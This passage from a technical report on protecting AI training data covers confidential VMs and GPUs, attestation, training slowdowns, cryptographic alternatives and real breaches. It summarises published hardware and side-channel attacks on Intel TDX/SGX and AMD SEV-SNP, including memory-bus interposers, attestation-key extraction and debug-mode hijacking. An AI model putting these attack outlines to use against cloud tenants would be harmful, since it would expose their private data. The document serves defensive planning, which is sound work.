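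4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation report. The GPU's report has to include a fresh random number from the virtual machine, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. A verifier checks the signatures, makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the GPU's certificate, and compares the reported hashes with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the hospital's key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine. The GPU also accepts work only after its attestation has succeeded.
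7. The training program decrypts the scans in the virtual machine's memory and starts training.
8. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the session keys.

The hospital shouldn't leave the verification to the cloud company, since a dishonest operator could approve everything. In Schambach and colleagues' design, the service that checks the reports and holds the keys runs in its own TEE, which the hospital attests first.

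The hospital also needs to check that the GPU isn't in NVIDIA's developer mode, which is meant for measuring performance. That mode encrypts data as usual but doesn't disable the performance counters that earlier attacks exploited. The attestation report shows which mode is active.

A GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each batch and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the encrypted batch and decrypts it in its own memory. Anyone else who reads the buffer gets only ciphertext. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also adds a check value to each message, which reveals any tampering. Both sides keep a counter that changes the encryption for each message, so two identical batches produce different ciphertext and an attacker can't replay an old message.

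TDX encrypts memory but not disks, so files need separate protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* recommends full-disk encryption inside the virtual machine. The encryption should cover checkpoints and swap space as well as the dataset, since the host can read anything the virtual machine writes to disk unencrypted.

### Which attackers this shuts out

With TDX or SEV-SNP, an intruder who reads a guest's memory from the host gets only ciphertext. The page cache with the decrypted scans is now inside the virtual machine, where the host kernel can't decrypt it, so an escape such as PwnEscape or Januscape no longer gives direct access to another customer's records. This protection doesn't depend on how quickly the cloud company installs kernel updates.

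Confidential mode also removes several routes for leaks between jobs on one GPU. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists both MIG and the Multi-Process Service as unsupported, so customers get whole GPUs. Several confidential virtual machines can still run on one host, each with its own GPU. They share parts of that host, so the timing channel through host memory that Song and colleagues found might still work between them.

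| Attacker | Direct access to the records | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Blocked, even after an escape to the host | Time shared parts of the host |
| Intruder with root on the host | Blocked | Observe memory accesses and timing, or stop the job |
| Intruder with root inside the virtual machine | Open | Copy everything, including the dataset key |
| Dishonest operator | Blocked, unless management tools give access to the virtual machine | Observe memory accesses and timing, or stop the job |
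| Person with physical access | Blocked for simple probes on main memory and the PCIe connection | Try more sophisticated attacks, or tap unencrypted links between GPUs |

This is the protection that the manufacturers intend. Researchers have broken parts of it, mostly with physical access or side channels.

A flaw inside the virtual machine is as serious as before. TDX requires the data owner to trust the guest's entire operating system, as *Confidential LLM Inference* points out, and attestation proves which kernel is running, but not that it is free of bugs. An operator who controls the network can send the guest any packets, so a remotely exploitable flaw like the one in Multipath TCP would let them into an unpatched guest. Data owners should therefore keep the guest kernel updated and remove the hashes of old versions from the approved list, so that nobody can start the job with an old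 kernel.

Management software such as Kubernetes, which many clouds use, can also give an operator access. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as root there. To prevent this, their design gives the keys to the training program instead of the whole virtual machine. A module in the guest kernel takes a hash of the program, and the key server releases the keys only if it recognises the hash. The module also disables the functions for copying a program's memory. Some of the team work for Scontain, which makes the software their design is built on, but the weakness they describe doesn't depend on that product.

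Training code has access to the records by design, even if it is malicious. Checking the code's hash ensures that the approved version runs, but this doesn't help if somebody tampered with a package before the approval. A developer's code could also hide records in the model's parameters, as Hur and colleagues describe. A hospital that doesn't trust the developer also has to inspect the code and limit what may leave the virtual machine.

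### What each GPU generation encrypts

NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode was the H100, introduced in 2022. In this mode, the GPU encrypts traffic to and from the host but not the contents of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM chips sit in the same package as the processor, where attaching a probe is very difficult, and access controls block the host's software from accessing the memory.

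The H100 also leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, so no other customer can use those links. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, someone with physical access might still tap them, but suitable equipment is hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. That would stop a casual thief, though probably not a government. An eavesdropper would get gradients and intermediate values rather than the training records themselves.

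Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, encrypts these links in hardware, but the feature arrived later than the chips. The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still limited confidential virtual machines on the B200 to one GPU. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later reported eight-GPU B200 systems running with full link encryption. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300.

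It is unclear whether Blackwell also encrypts its HBM, because *Confidential LLM Inference* and *CloakLM* disagree. According to the August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts the traffic to those chips. The notes don't include a similar statement about the B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but its detailed list of what the B200 encrypts covers only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. Data owners should assume that only access controls protect the B200's HBM until NVIDIA clearly confirms otherwise. HBM encryption matters mainly to those worried about a well-equipped laboratory opening the package, because the access controls already block the host's software.

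| GPU | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | Most GPUs in one confidential system |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 |
| B200 | Access-controlled; sources disagree about encryption | Encrypted | 8 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | None in confidential mode (August 2025) | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | "Protected" | Inside the protected area | 72 |

The last row describes a rack-sized system from the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it as a single protected area of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA uses the word "protects" for the GPU memory, which could mean encryption or access control.

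*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100's confidential mode, concludes that NVIDIA's lack of transparency makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system can withstand attacks.

### How much slower training gets

The most useful measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who wrote it, work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has an interest in showing that confidential computing has low overhead. Their method was careful, though. They ran each job twice on the same server, with the same disks and eight B200s, and changed only the confidential computing settings of the GPUs and the virtual machine.

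| Training job on eight B200s | Normal step | Confidential step | Increase | Added to a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 4.0 days |
| The same model, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 7.2 days |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 3.3 days |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The formats bf16 and FP8 store numbers in 16 and 8 bits. The last column assumes that every step slows down equally. For the first job, that gives

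$$30\ \text{days}\times\left(\frac{15.8}{13.95}-1\right)\approx 4.0\ \text{days}.$$

A customer who pays by the hour would also pay about 13 percent more. That is probably acceptable to a hospital that otherwise couldn't use a cloud.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They had split each layer of the dense model across all eight GPUs, which had to combine partial results in every layer. The arithmetic ran at normal speed because the GPU works on unencrypted numbers. The GPUs drew less power in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting.

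Encrypted traffic doesn't fully explain the FP8 result, though. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 makes each step shorter, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But in their own test, the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even without encryption. They also found that encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by at most about 18 percent. At that rate, a step that did nothing but exchange data would take

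$$\frac{1}{1-0.18}-1\approx 22\ \text{percent}$$

longer, and the FP8 step took 24 percent longer although it also included arithmetic. Other costs probably contributed. Very small messages between GPUs took about four times as long with encryption. Starting a routine on a single GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because commands to the GPU are encrypted too. Whatever the cause, bf16 was the faster format for this model in both modes.

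Moving the training data into the GPU adds little delay by comparison. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s through the encrypted buffers in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. At those speeds, the 617 MB batch of 1,024 ImageNet pictures from earlier would take 0.06 to 0.18 seconds to transfer instead of 0.01. A program can often prepare the next batch while the GPU is working on the current one, which hides some of this delay. Text adds almost no delay because a training job reads so little of it per second.

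These results come from one server, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. Both happen once per start, so they should matter little in a run that lasts weeks.

The slowdown that confidential computing causes in a finished model is a poor guide to the slowdown in training. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed, but it measured this on a model answering queries. In its B300 tests, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Schambach and colleagues found losses of 35 to 63 percent on an H200, depending on how many requests the model handled at once. Asad and Grunseid found losses of up to 39 percent on a single B200 with standard software, but under 1 percent in another test with modified software and a different model. The software can matter more than the GPU, so anyone planning an expensive run should first test their own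 training program for a few hours.

According to the August 2025 release notes, a long run in the H100's eight-GPU mode can also exhaust the counter that makes each message unique under an encryption key, after which transfers fail. At that time, NVIDIA's software couldn't replace the keys during a run in that mode or on single B200s, so operators had to restart the virtual machine. Those who already restart every week or two for kernel updates would get new keys at the same time. The data owner has to add each updated kernel to the approved list before the restart, or the key server will reject the job.

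### Why a study of the H100 found a 41-fold slowdown

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger slowdowns. On four H100-style confidential GPUs, training steps took on average 8.68 times as long as without confidential computing. Steps for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, took 41.6 times as long.

Lee and colleagues obtained these figures by emulation, because no available driver could encrypt the links between H100s within one confidential virtual machine. They wrote their own encryption routines and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary processing units. On single-GPU jobs, the emulated times differed from those of a real confidential H100 by 13 to 16 percent for two image models and by an average of 1.3 percent for the language models. This comparison couldn't cover encrypted NVLink traffic, because the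 H100 doesn't support it.

Their analysis shows why the number of messages matters so much. The GPUs averaged their gradients with ring all-reduce. With $n$ GPUs, this takes $n-1$ rounds to add up the gradients and another $n-1$ to distribute the result. In each round, a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If the program does this $k$ times per training step, each GPU performs

$$4k(n-1)$$

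encryptions and decryptions. PyTorch sends gradients in small portions so that it can start before the backward pass has finished. For GPT-2 XL it did so 142 times per step, which on four GPUs means $4\times142\times3=1{,}704$ operations. Without encryption, these exchanges took up at most 2.6 percent of the step.

Lee and colleagues cut the encryption overhead by 90 percent by raising a PyTorch setting so that each exchange carried about 430 MB instead of 44 MB, which left only nine exchanges per step. Training then took 3.03 times as long as without encryption on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two. In their tests with FSDP, a method that divides the model among the GPUs, the increase was only 21 percent on two GPUs.

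The B200 results are much better mainly because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, whereas Lee and colleagues' encryption routines competed with the training. The choice of job also made a difference. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL with one short text per GPU at a time, so each step did very little arithmetic but still required a full exchange of gradients, while Asad and Grunseid's steps lasted many seconds.

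H100 users don't face a 41-fold slowdown, because Protected PCIe leaves the links unencrypted. Lee and colleagues estimated the slowdown from encrypting them, a protection the H100 doesn't offer. Their figures are still good evidence that encrypting these links in software is impractical for large models, and that developers should avoid sending many small messages over encrypted links.

### Training across many machines

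Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of machines. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads gradients directly from GPU memory through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's 2025 documents list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on their B200 system in 2026.

The gradients therefore take a longer route. The GPU encrypts them and writes them to a bounce buffer, and the processor decrypts them inside the virtual machine and encrypts them again for the network. The receiving machine reverses these steps. The driver encrypts or decrypts the data for each GPU on a single processor core, so adding cores doesn't speed up this work.

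Nobody appears to have measured this on a real confidential cluster, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose many machines each hold a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model, divided among eight GPUs, and average their gradients after every step. With two bytes per number and ring all-reduce, each GPU sends about

$$2\times\frac{41\times10^{9}\times2\ \text{bytes}}{8}\approx 20.5\ \text{GB}$$

per step and receives the same amount. A network card that carries 400 gigabits per second could send this in 0.4 seconds. Through the encrypted buffers, it would take 2 seconds at 10 GB/s and 6 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, before counting the second encryption for the network. Compared with a step of 15.8 seconds, that is an extra 13 to 37 percent if the program can't hide any of the delay behind arithmetic. Smaller batches would make it worse, because the GPUs would exchange the same amount of data more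 often.

The delay is large but doesn't rule out confidential training on several machines. Developers could reduce it by processing more data between exchanges, though very large batches can make training less effective. Jobs that fit on one server avoid the delay, and Asad and Grunseid's tests show that one server is enough to train a model with 41 billion parameters. The Vera Rubin rack would let jobs use up to 72 GPUs without this delay, up from eight, but runs that span several racks would still depend on the network.

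An operator also has to set aside whole servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 Kubernetes software require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs has to take all of the host's GPUs in a single virtual machine.

A standard called TDISP should remove much of the detour. It lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory, without bounce buffers, while hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could again exchange gradients directly without exposing them to the host. The processor must support it too, and any PCIe switch between the devices must pass the encrypted traffic through.

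NVIDIA is inconsistent about whether TDISP is available. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors and software, and in another as a future feature. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that the hardware and driver support it needs wasn't yet shipping for the system they tested. A customer who needs TDISP should ask the cloud company for a working demonstration with both the GPU and the network card.

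Cloud customers can already rent confidential virtual machines with H100s on Microsoft's Azure, as Lee and colleagues note. There is much less public evidence of production use for training than for answering queries. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models, but as benchmarks. Schambach and colleagues designed their system for both training and inference but tested only inference. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on one eight-GPU server could reasonably start now, after a short trial. A developer whose run needs thousands of GPUs has good reason to wait or to protect the cluster in other ways, because the direct network path is missing.

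## Attacks on confidential computing, and cryptographic alternatives

A confidential virtual machine protects training data only if its encrypted memory leaks no information and its attestation report is genuine. Since 2025, researchers have extracted information from encrypted memory and forged attestation reports, in some cases with a cheap circuit board inside the server and in others with software alone.

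### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel's early SGX chips could protect up to 512 MB of memory. To raise this to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to a simpler kind of encryption, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026). The ciphertext $c$ of a 16-byte block now depends only on the key $k$, the content $p$ and the address $a$:

$$c = E_k(p,\,a).$$

AMD's SEV-SNP has the same property. Because the formula contains no counter, the encryption lacks freshness, meaning that the processor can't distinguish current data from old data. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its address, it decrypts without error. Writing the same content to the same address twice also produces the same ciphertext, so an observer learns that the content was the same. Researchers call this leak the ciphertext side channel.

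The ciphertext side channel can undo the protection of oblivious code. An oblivious sort, for example, writes both items back after every comparison. Their ciphertexts change only if the sort swapped them, so anyone who can see the ciphertexts learns the result of every comparison. *Cipherfix* describes a way to find the sensitive writes in an existing program and mask the data before each one.

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor could originally read the ciphertext directly. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) also used the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages to new addresses to test guesses about a page's content. AMD's Zen 5 processors have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. On TDX, an attacker needs hardware on the memory bus to read the ciphertext.

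### Recovering a network's inputs

Suppose a neuron's running total is 3.2, and the program is about to add the next pixel multiplied by a weight of 0.7. If the pixel is 0, the total stays at 3.2 and the ciphertext repeats. If the pixel is 0.5, the total becomes 3.55 and the ciphertext changes. For a white digit on a black background, the repeats roughly trace the digit's outline.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used write patterns of this kind to recover the inputs of neural networks inside TEEs. Yuan's thesis, *Side Channel Analysis for AI Infrastructures* (2024), reports recovering pictures and videos. The ciphertext gives only partial information, so a direct reconstruction is blurred. To compensate, the attack favours results that look like realistic pictures, which means some of the fine detail may come from the attacker's image model rather than the input. The recovered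 images are therefore strong evidence of what an input showed, but weaker evidence of its details.

In a related attack, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one recording of ciphertext changes to generate parameters for a substitute network that did the same job as the original model. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of parameters, with test accuracies of 77 to 97 percent. An attacker can then use the substitute for membership inference.

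Both attacks were tested only on networks that had finished training. Training on a CPU inside a TEE would expose similar patterns, but they should be harder to interpret because the parameters change at every step. Training on a GPU is much less exposed, because the arithmetic takes place in GPU memory and data sent there is encrypted using a counter. Data loading still uses the CPU's memory, so a program that decodes images or looks up words could leak information.

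### Circuit boards on the memory bus

An attacker can see or change the ciphertext of a running server by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Earlier estimates put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but three attacks published in 2025 showed that it can cost less than $1,000. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
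|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Reads and changes SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Extracts an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Extracts an attestation key valid for SGX and TDX; extracts signing keys from a SEV-SNP guest |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Reads TDX memory and forges TDX attestation; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

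Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can read or replace data through the second address. KU Leuven, where part of the team behind Battering RAM works, says that Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack from 2024, but that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. Intel's processors prove that they are genuine with a signing key, which a special enclave protects. To sign a report, the enclave picks a one-time secret number $k$ and uses a few bits of it at a time to choose entries from a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every table entry, then watched which one the enclave read. If each lookup used four bits, for instance, 64 lookups would give away a 256-bit number. The rest is algebra. With a signature $(r,s)$, a message hash $h$ and a public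 constant $n$, the private key is

$$d=\frac{s\,k-h}{r}\pmod n .$$

The attack needed only one signature, but the attacker must also control the operating system. The equipment monitors only one memory channel, and the operating system has to place the right data there. That isn't much of an obstacle for a dishonest operator. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 with ciphertext hiding enabled.

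DDRop is the more worrying attack for training data because it can read a running victim's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer that causes an error in a write command and suppresses the warning, so the old data stays in memory. When TDX's trusted firmware clears a new page table, the interposer discards those writes and leaves the attacker's entries in place. The attacker can use them to corrupt the settings of another customer's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of switching on the machine's debug mode. The hypervisor can then copy the machine's memory unencrypted and restore the original settings. On a training machine, that memory would include the page cache and the data-loading workers.

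An attacker can install the board in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. TDX's stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, blocks the debug-mode attack, so data owners should ask for it. But it doesn't stop attackers from forging the attestation of a virtual machine they run themselves.

### What a forged report does to GPU protection

None of these attacks broke into an NVIDIA GPU. That wasn't necessary, because a confidential GPU job relies on two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. A stolen Intel key let Chuang and colleagues sign a false report for any processor, and they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a notebook server and a language-model front end, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

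A training job would probably fail in the same way. The hospital's key server would accept the false reports and send the dataset key to an ordinary machine, where the operator could read every record, whereas a side channel exposes only fragments. Chuang and colleagues defeated the step that protects the key, but they didn't demonstrate the attack on a dataset.

Guards at the data centre don't fully prevent this, because the stolen key can come from any suitable server. An attacker could buy one, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere, as long as they can divert the hospital's connection. Chuang and colleagues recommend that data owners accept only listed processors in places known to be secure.

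Even a genuine attestation report doesn't always prove which machine is on the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption of internet traffic. An attacker could relay a genuine report so that the client checked one machine and sent its data to another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

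### Breaks that need only software

SEV-SNP has also failed repeatedly without physical tampering. It relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table at start-up. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a single write to the table was enough to break SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5, all the generations that support it.

Four later attacks, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, exploit the network of connections inside AMD's processors. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that all four are possible because AMD's design lets the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and the hypervisor configure these connections, even though it treats both as potential attackers. With Fabricked, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected the security processor's messages and gained read and write access to a victim's memory.

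In Mior, the operator redirects the security processor's writes from main memory to a graphics card. The card returns the expected values when the processor checks them, so start-up finishes normally while part of the real table stays empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers then switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and could read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, though on only one processor model. An operator of GPU servers has the BIOS access and graphics cards needed for the attack.

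Skyfall, published in the same week, reads data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache when the hypervisor deliberately makes the virtual machine fail to start. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, which in a training job could open the stored dataset and checkpoints. They changed the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could step through the program instead.

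TDX has a better record, at least against software attacks. Most published attacks observe a guest without taking it over. Intel added a defence against running a guest one instruction at a time, but *TDXploit* got around it with an accuracy above 99.99 percent. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed how a host can infer sensitive data from a guest's memory accesses, and named language models that process users' prompts as a workload at risk. Intel's reply (2026) again leaves the defence to developers, but few training programs have such a defence.

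Google notes that earlier reviews with Intel and by Microsoft found several vulnerabilities in TDX's own software, so more serious breaks are possible. For now, though, a data owner worried mainly about remote attackers has good reason to prefer TDX to SEV-SNP.

AMD treats attacks like Mior and Skyfall as its responsibility. It issued firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall in August 2026, and planned to give server makers the remaining platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A SEV-SNP attestation report includes firmware versions, so data owners should set a minimum version and raise it after each fix.

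### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's design

For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how the H100's confidential mode works. They modified the open part of the driver to record its messages, watched the closed parts from outside and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

An initial scan checked which of the GPU's control registers the host could still read in confidential mode. Of all 4.2 million positions, 99.78 percent returned zero, so the barrier hides almost everything. Another 1,042 positions returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do.

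The researchers then identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for control commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves the headers and queue positions readable. A host could follow the driver's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Larger transfers through the GPU's control processor took longer, so their timing could reveal their size. In tests with transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes, only the larger ones took noticeably longer.

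Another weakness is in how GPU memory is erased. The driver signs the erase commands, so the host can't change them, but a dishonest host could interfere with the signal that reports completion, which has no protection. The study doesn't show that anyone could recover old data this way, and the GPU also wipes its memory when it resets.

None of the findings exposed a training record, though they revealed facts about the job and some risk of interference. But the researchers couldn't examine the path that matters most for training, because datasets and model parameters travel through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. They could only infer that CUDA encrypts this data properly. They also couldn't examine the multi-GPU mode that a larger training job needs, because the test machine's software supported confidential mode on only one of its eight H100s at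 a time. NVIDIA could settle much of this by opening the code to independent reviewers.

### When the operator of the building is the adversary

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks, but say that such attacks fall outside the protection they promise. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against replayed data if the attacker has physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so they will remain vulnerable. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail.

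The reply is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its cloud company to guard the building and wants protection from hackers, other customers and remote administrators, none of whom can insert a circuit board. A large cloud company also has much to lose if customers catch it tampering with servers.

Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider out, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It no longer does this when the provider has physical access to the server, so it doesn't protect a hospital whose adversary is the company that runs the building. That company controls the BIOS and hypervisor, can open the server whenever it likes, and can buy the attack equipment for less than the price of a laptop.

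Intel advises customers to find out who controls a machine, and lets owners identify their machines through certificates. This helps a hospital make sure its data goes to the company it chose, but doesn't help if that company is dishonest. An independent party could inspect and seal the servers, but the hospital would then have to trust the inspector.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders. An honest cloud company can limit the first two with locked racks and checks on new hardware, but it may have to obey a court order. A hospital that fears a foreign government should therefore carefully choose both the chip and the country where its model is trained.

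### Secure multi-party computation

Cryptography offers ways to train without a trusted chip. In secure multi-party computation, the data owner splits every number into random-looking shares and gives them to different organisations. For example, 7 could become 30 and −23. Neither share alone reveals the number (real systems use remainders, so that the size of a share gives no hint). To add two secret numbers, each organisation adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the organisations want $xy$ and already hold shares of random numbers $a$, $b$ and their product $ab$. They reveal only the differences $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$, and compute

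$$xy=ab+d\,b+e\,a+d\,e .$$

With $x=7$, $y=3$, $a=5$ and $b=1$, this gives $5+2+10+4=21$. The random numbers hide $x$ and $y$, but the organisations have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications. Training a network takes billions of multiplications. The method also fails if enough organisations pool their shares.

In 2021, Tan and colleagues' CryptGPU ran training steps on image networks with more than 60 million parameters, among the largest models in published work on this kind of training. A year later, Watson, Wagh and Popa's Piranha trained a version of the image model VGG16 from start to finish in a little over a day. An ordinary GPU can do comparable training on small images in minutes, so Piranha is at least hundreds of times slower. If training were 500 times slower, a one-day job would take about 16 months.

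### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, one untrusted machine computes directly on encrypted numbers. If it adds the ciphertexts of 3 and 4, the result decrypts to 7, and multiplication works similarly. Only the data owner has the key, so even an operator who copies all the machine's memory learns nothing about the records. Each ciphertext contains a little random noise that grows with every operation, so the machine has to refresh the ciphertexts regularly before the noise ruins the result. This refreshing is very slow. Functions such as ReLU also have to be replaced with combinations of additions and multiplications, or computed with special techniques that take extra time.

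In 2019, Nandakumar and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to train a small three-layer network on one batch of 60 encrypted digits. One pass through the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST would take

$$\frac{60{,}000}{60}\times 40\ \text{minutes}=40{,}000\ \text{minutes}\approx 28\ \text{days}.$$

An unprotected computer can do this in a few seconds, so encryption makes it at least several hundred thousand times slower. Later work became practical by encrypting less of the training. With HETAL, from 2023, the data owner first runs the records through all of the model except its last layer. HETAL then trains only that layer on encrypted data, which took between 9 and 58 minutes on five datasets.

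In 2025, Frery and colleagues applied homomorphic encryption to fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In their design, rented machines do most of the arithmetic on encrypted values, while the data owner coordinates the training and does the remaining steps. They showed that the model still learned with the rounded numbers the encryption requires, and measured the speed of the encrypted arithmetic on a GPU. These tests are weaker evidence than a complete encrypted training run, but the design is promising for small fine-tuning jobs.

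For large training runs, neither method is a realistic replacement for confidential computing, which had a measured slowdown of 11 to 24 percent on eight B200s. Both methods suit small models, or a few layers of a larger one, when the records are too sensitive to entrust to any outside operator. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a larger model but can't trust the data center's operator would usually do better to buy a server and keep it in its own locked room.

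## How training data has been lost in practice, and how clusters are run to prevent it

In most of the cases that became public between 2023 and 2026, the training data could be reached with an access key or a carelessly created sharing link. A locked server room stops someone from attaching a circuit board to the memory, but no publicly known thief has taken training data that way.

### Open storage and open clusters

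Microsoft's AI researchers used GitHub to share training data for image-recognition models. Their download link contained an SAS token, which gives anyone with the link access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The creator of such a link can limit it to certain files, but TechTarget reported that this one gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private files. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, these included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

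The link stayed open for three years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years*. Fortune (2023) reported that Wiz found it in June 2023, and that Microsoft revoked it and told customers that none of their data had been exposed. The training data was meant to be public, so nobody stole a private dataset, but one stored in the same account would have been open too. Ordinary storage encryption wouldn't have protected it, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid link.

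The ShadowRay attacks exploited Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a job across many machines. Ray runs code for anyone who can reach its control interface over the network (CVE-2023-48022). Its developers dispute that this is a flaw because they expect operators to keep Ray on a closed network. Oligo Security, which discovered the first campaign, notes that a training cluster usually has access to datasets and models, on disk or in remote storage. An intruder who submits a job to the cluster can have the same access.

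*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a second campaign that took over Ray clusters and used them to spread further. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* reports that the campaign combined cryptocurrency mining with data theft, and that more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed. Attackers could reach these servers, but they may have copied far fewer datasets.

### Suppliers and the keys they hold

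The known case closest to a theft from a rented training cluster happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders first used stolen internal credentials to reach keys stored in a few customers' evaluation jobs. Later that month they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they used this access to run their own job on those machines. They obtained billing records, parts of some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. An attacker who breaks into an honest cloud provider can therefore gain the same powers a dishonest provider would have.

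The damage spread to Fireworks' customers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent traces, the records of what AI agents did in users' projects. Cursor was allowed to train on these traces, but some still contained working credentials. The attackers used those credentials to plant a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). They also got into several internal systems and customer data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

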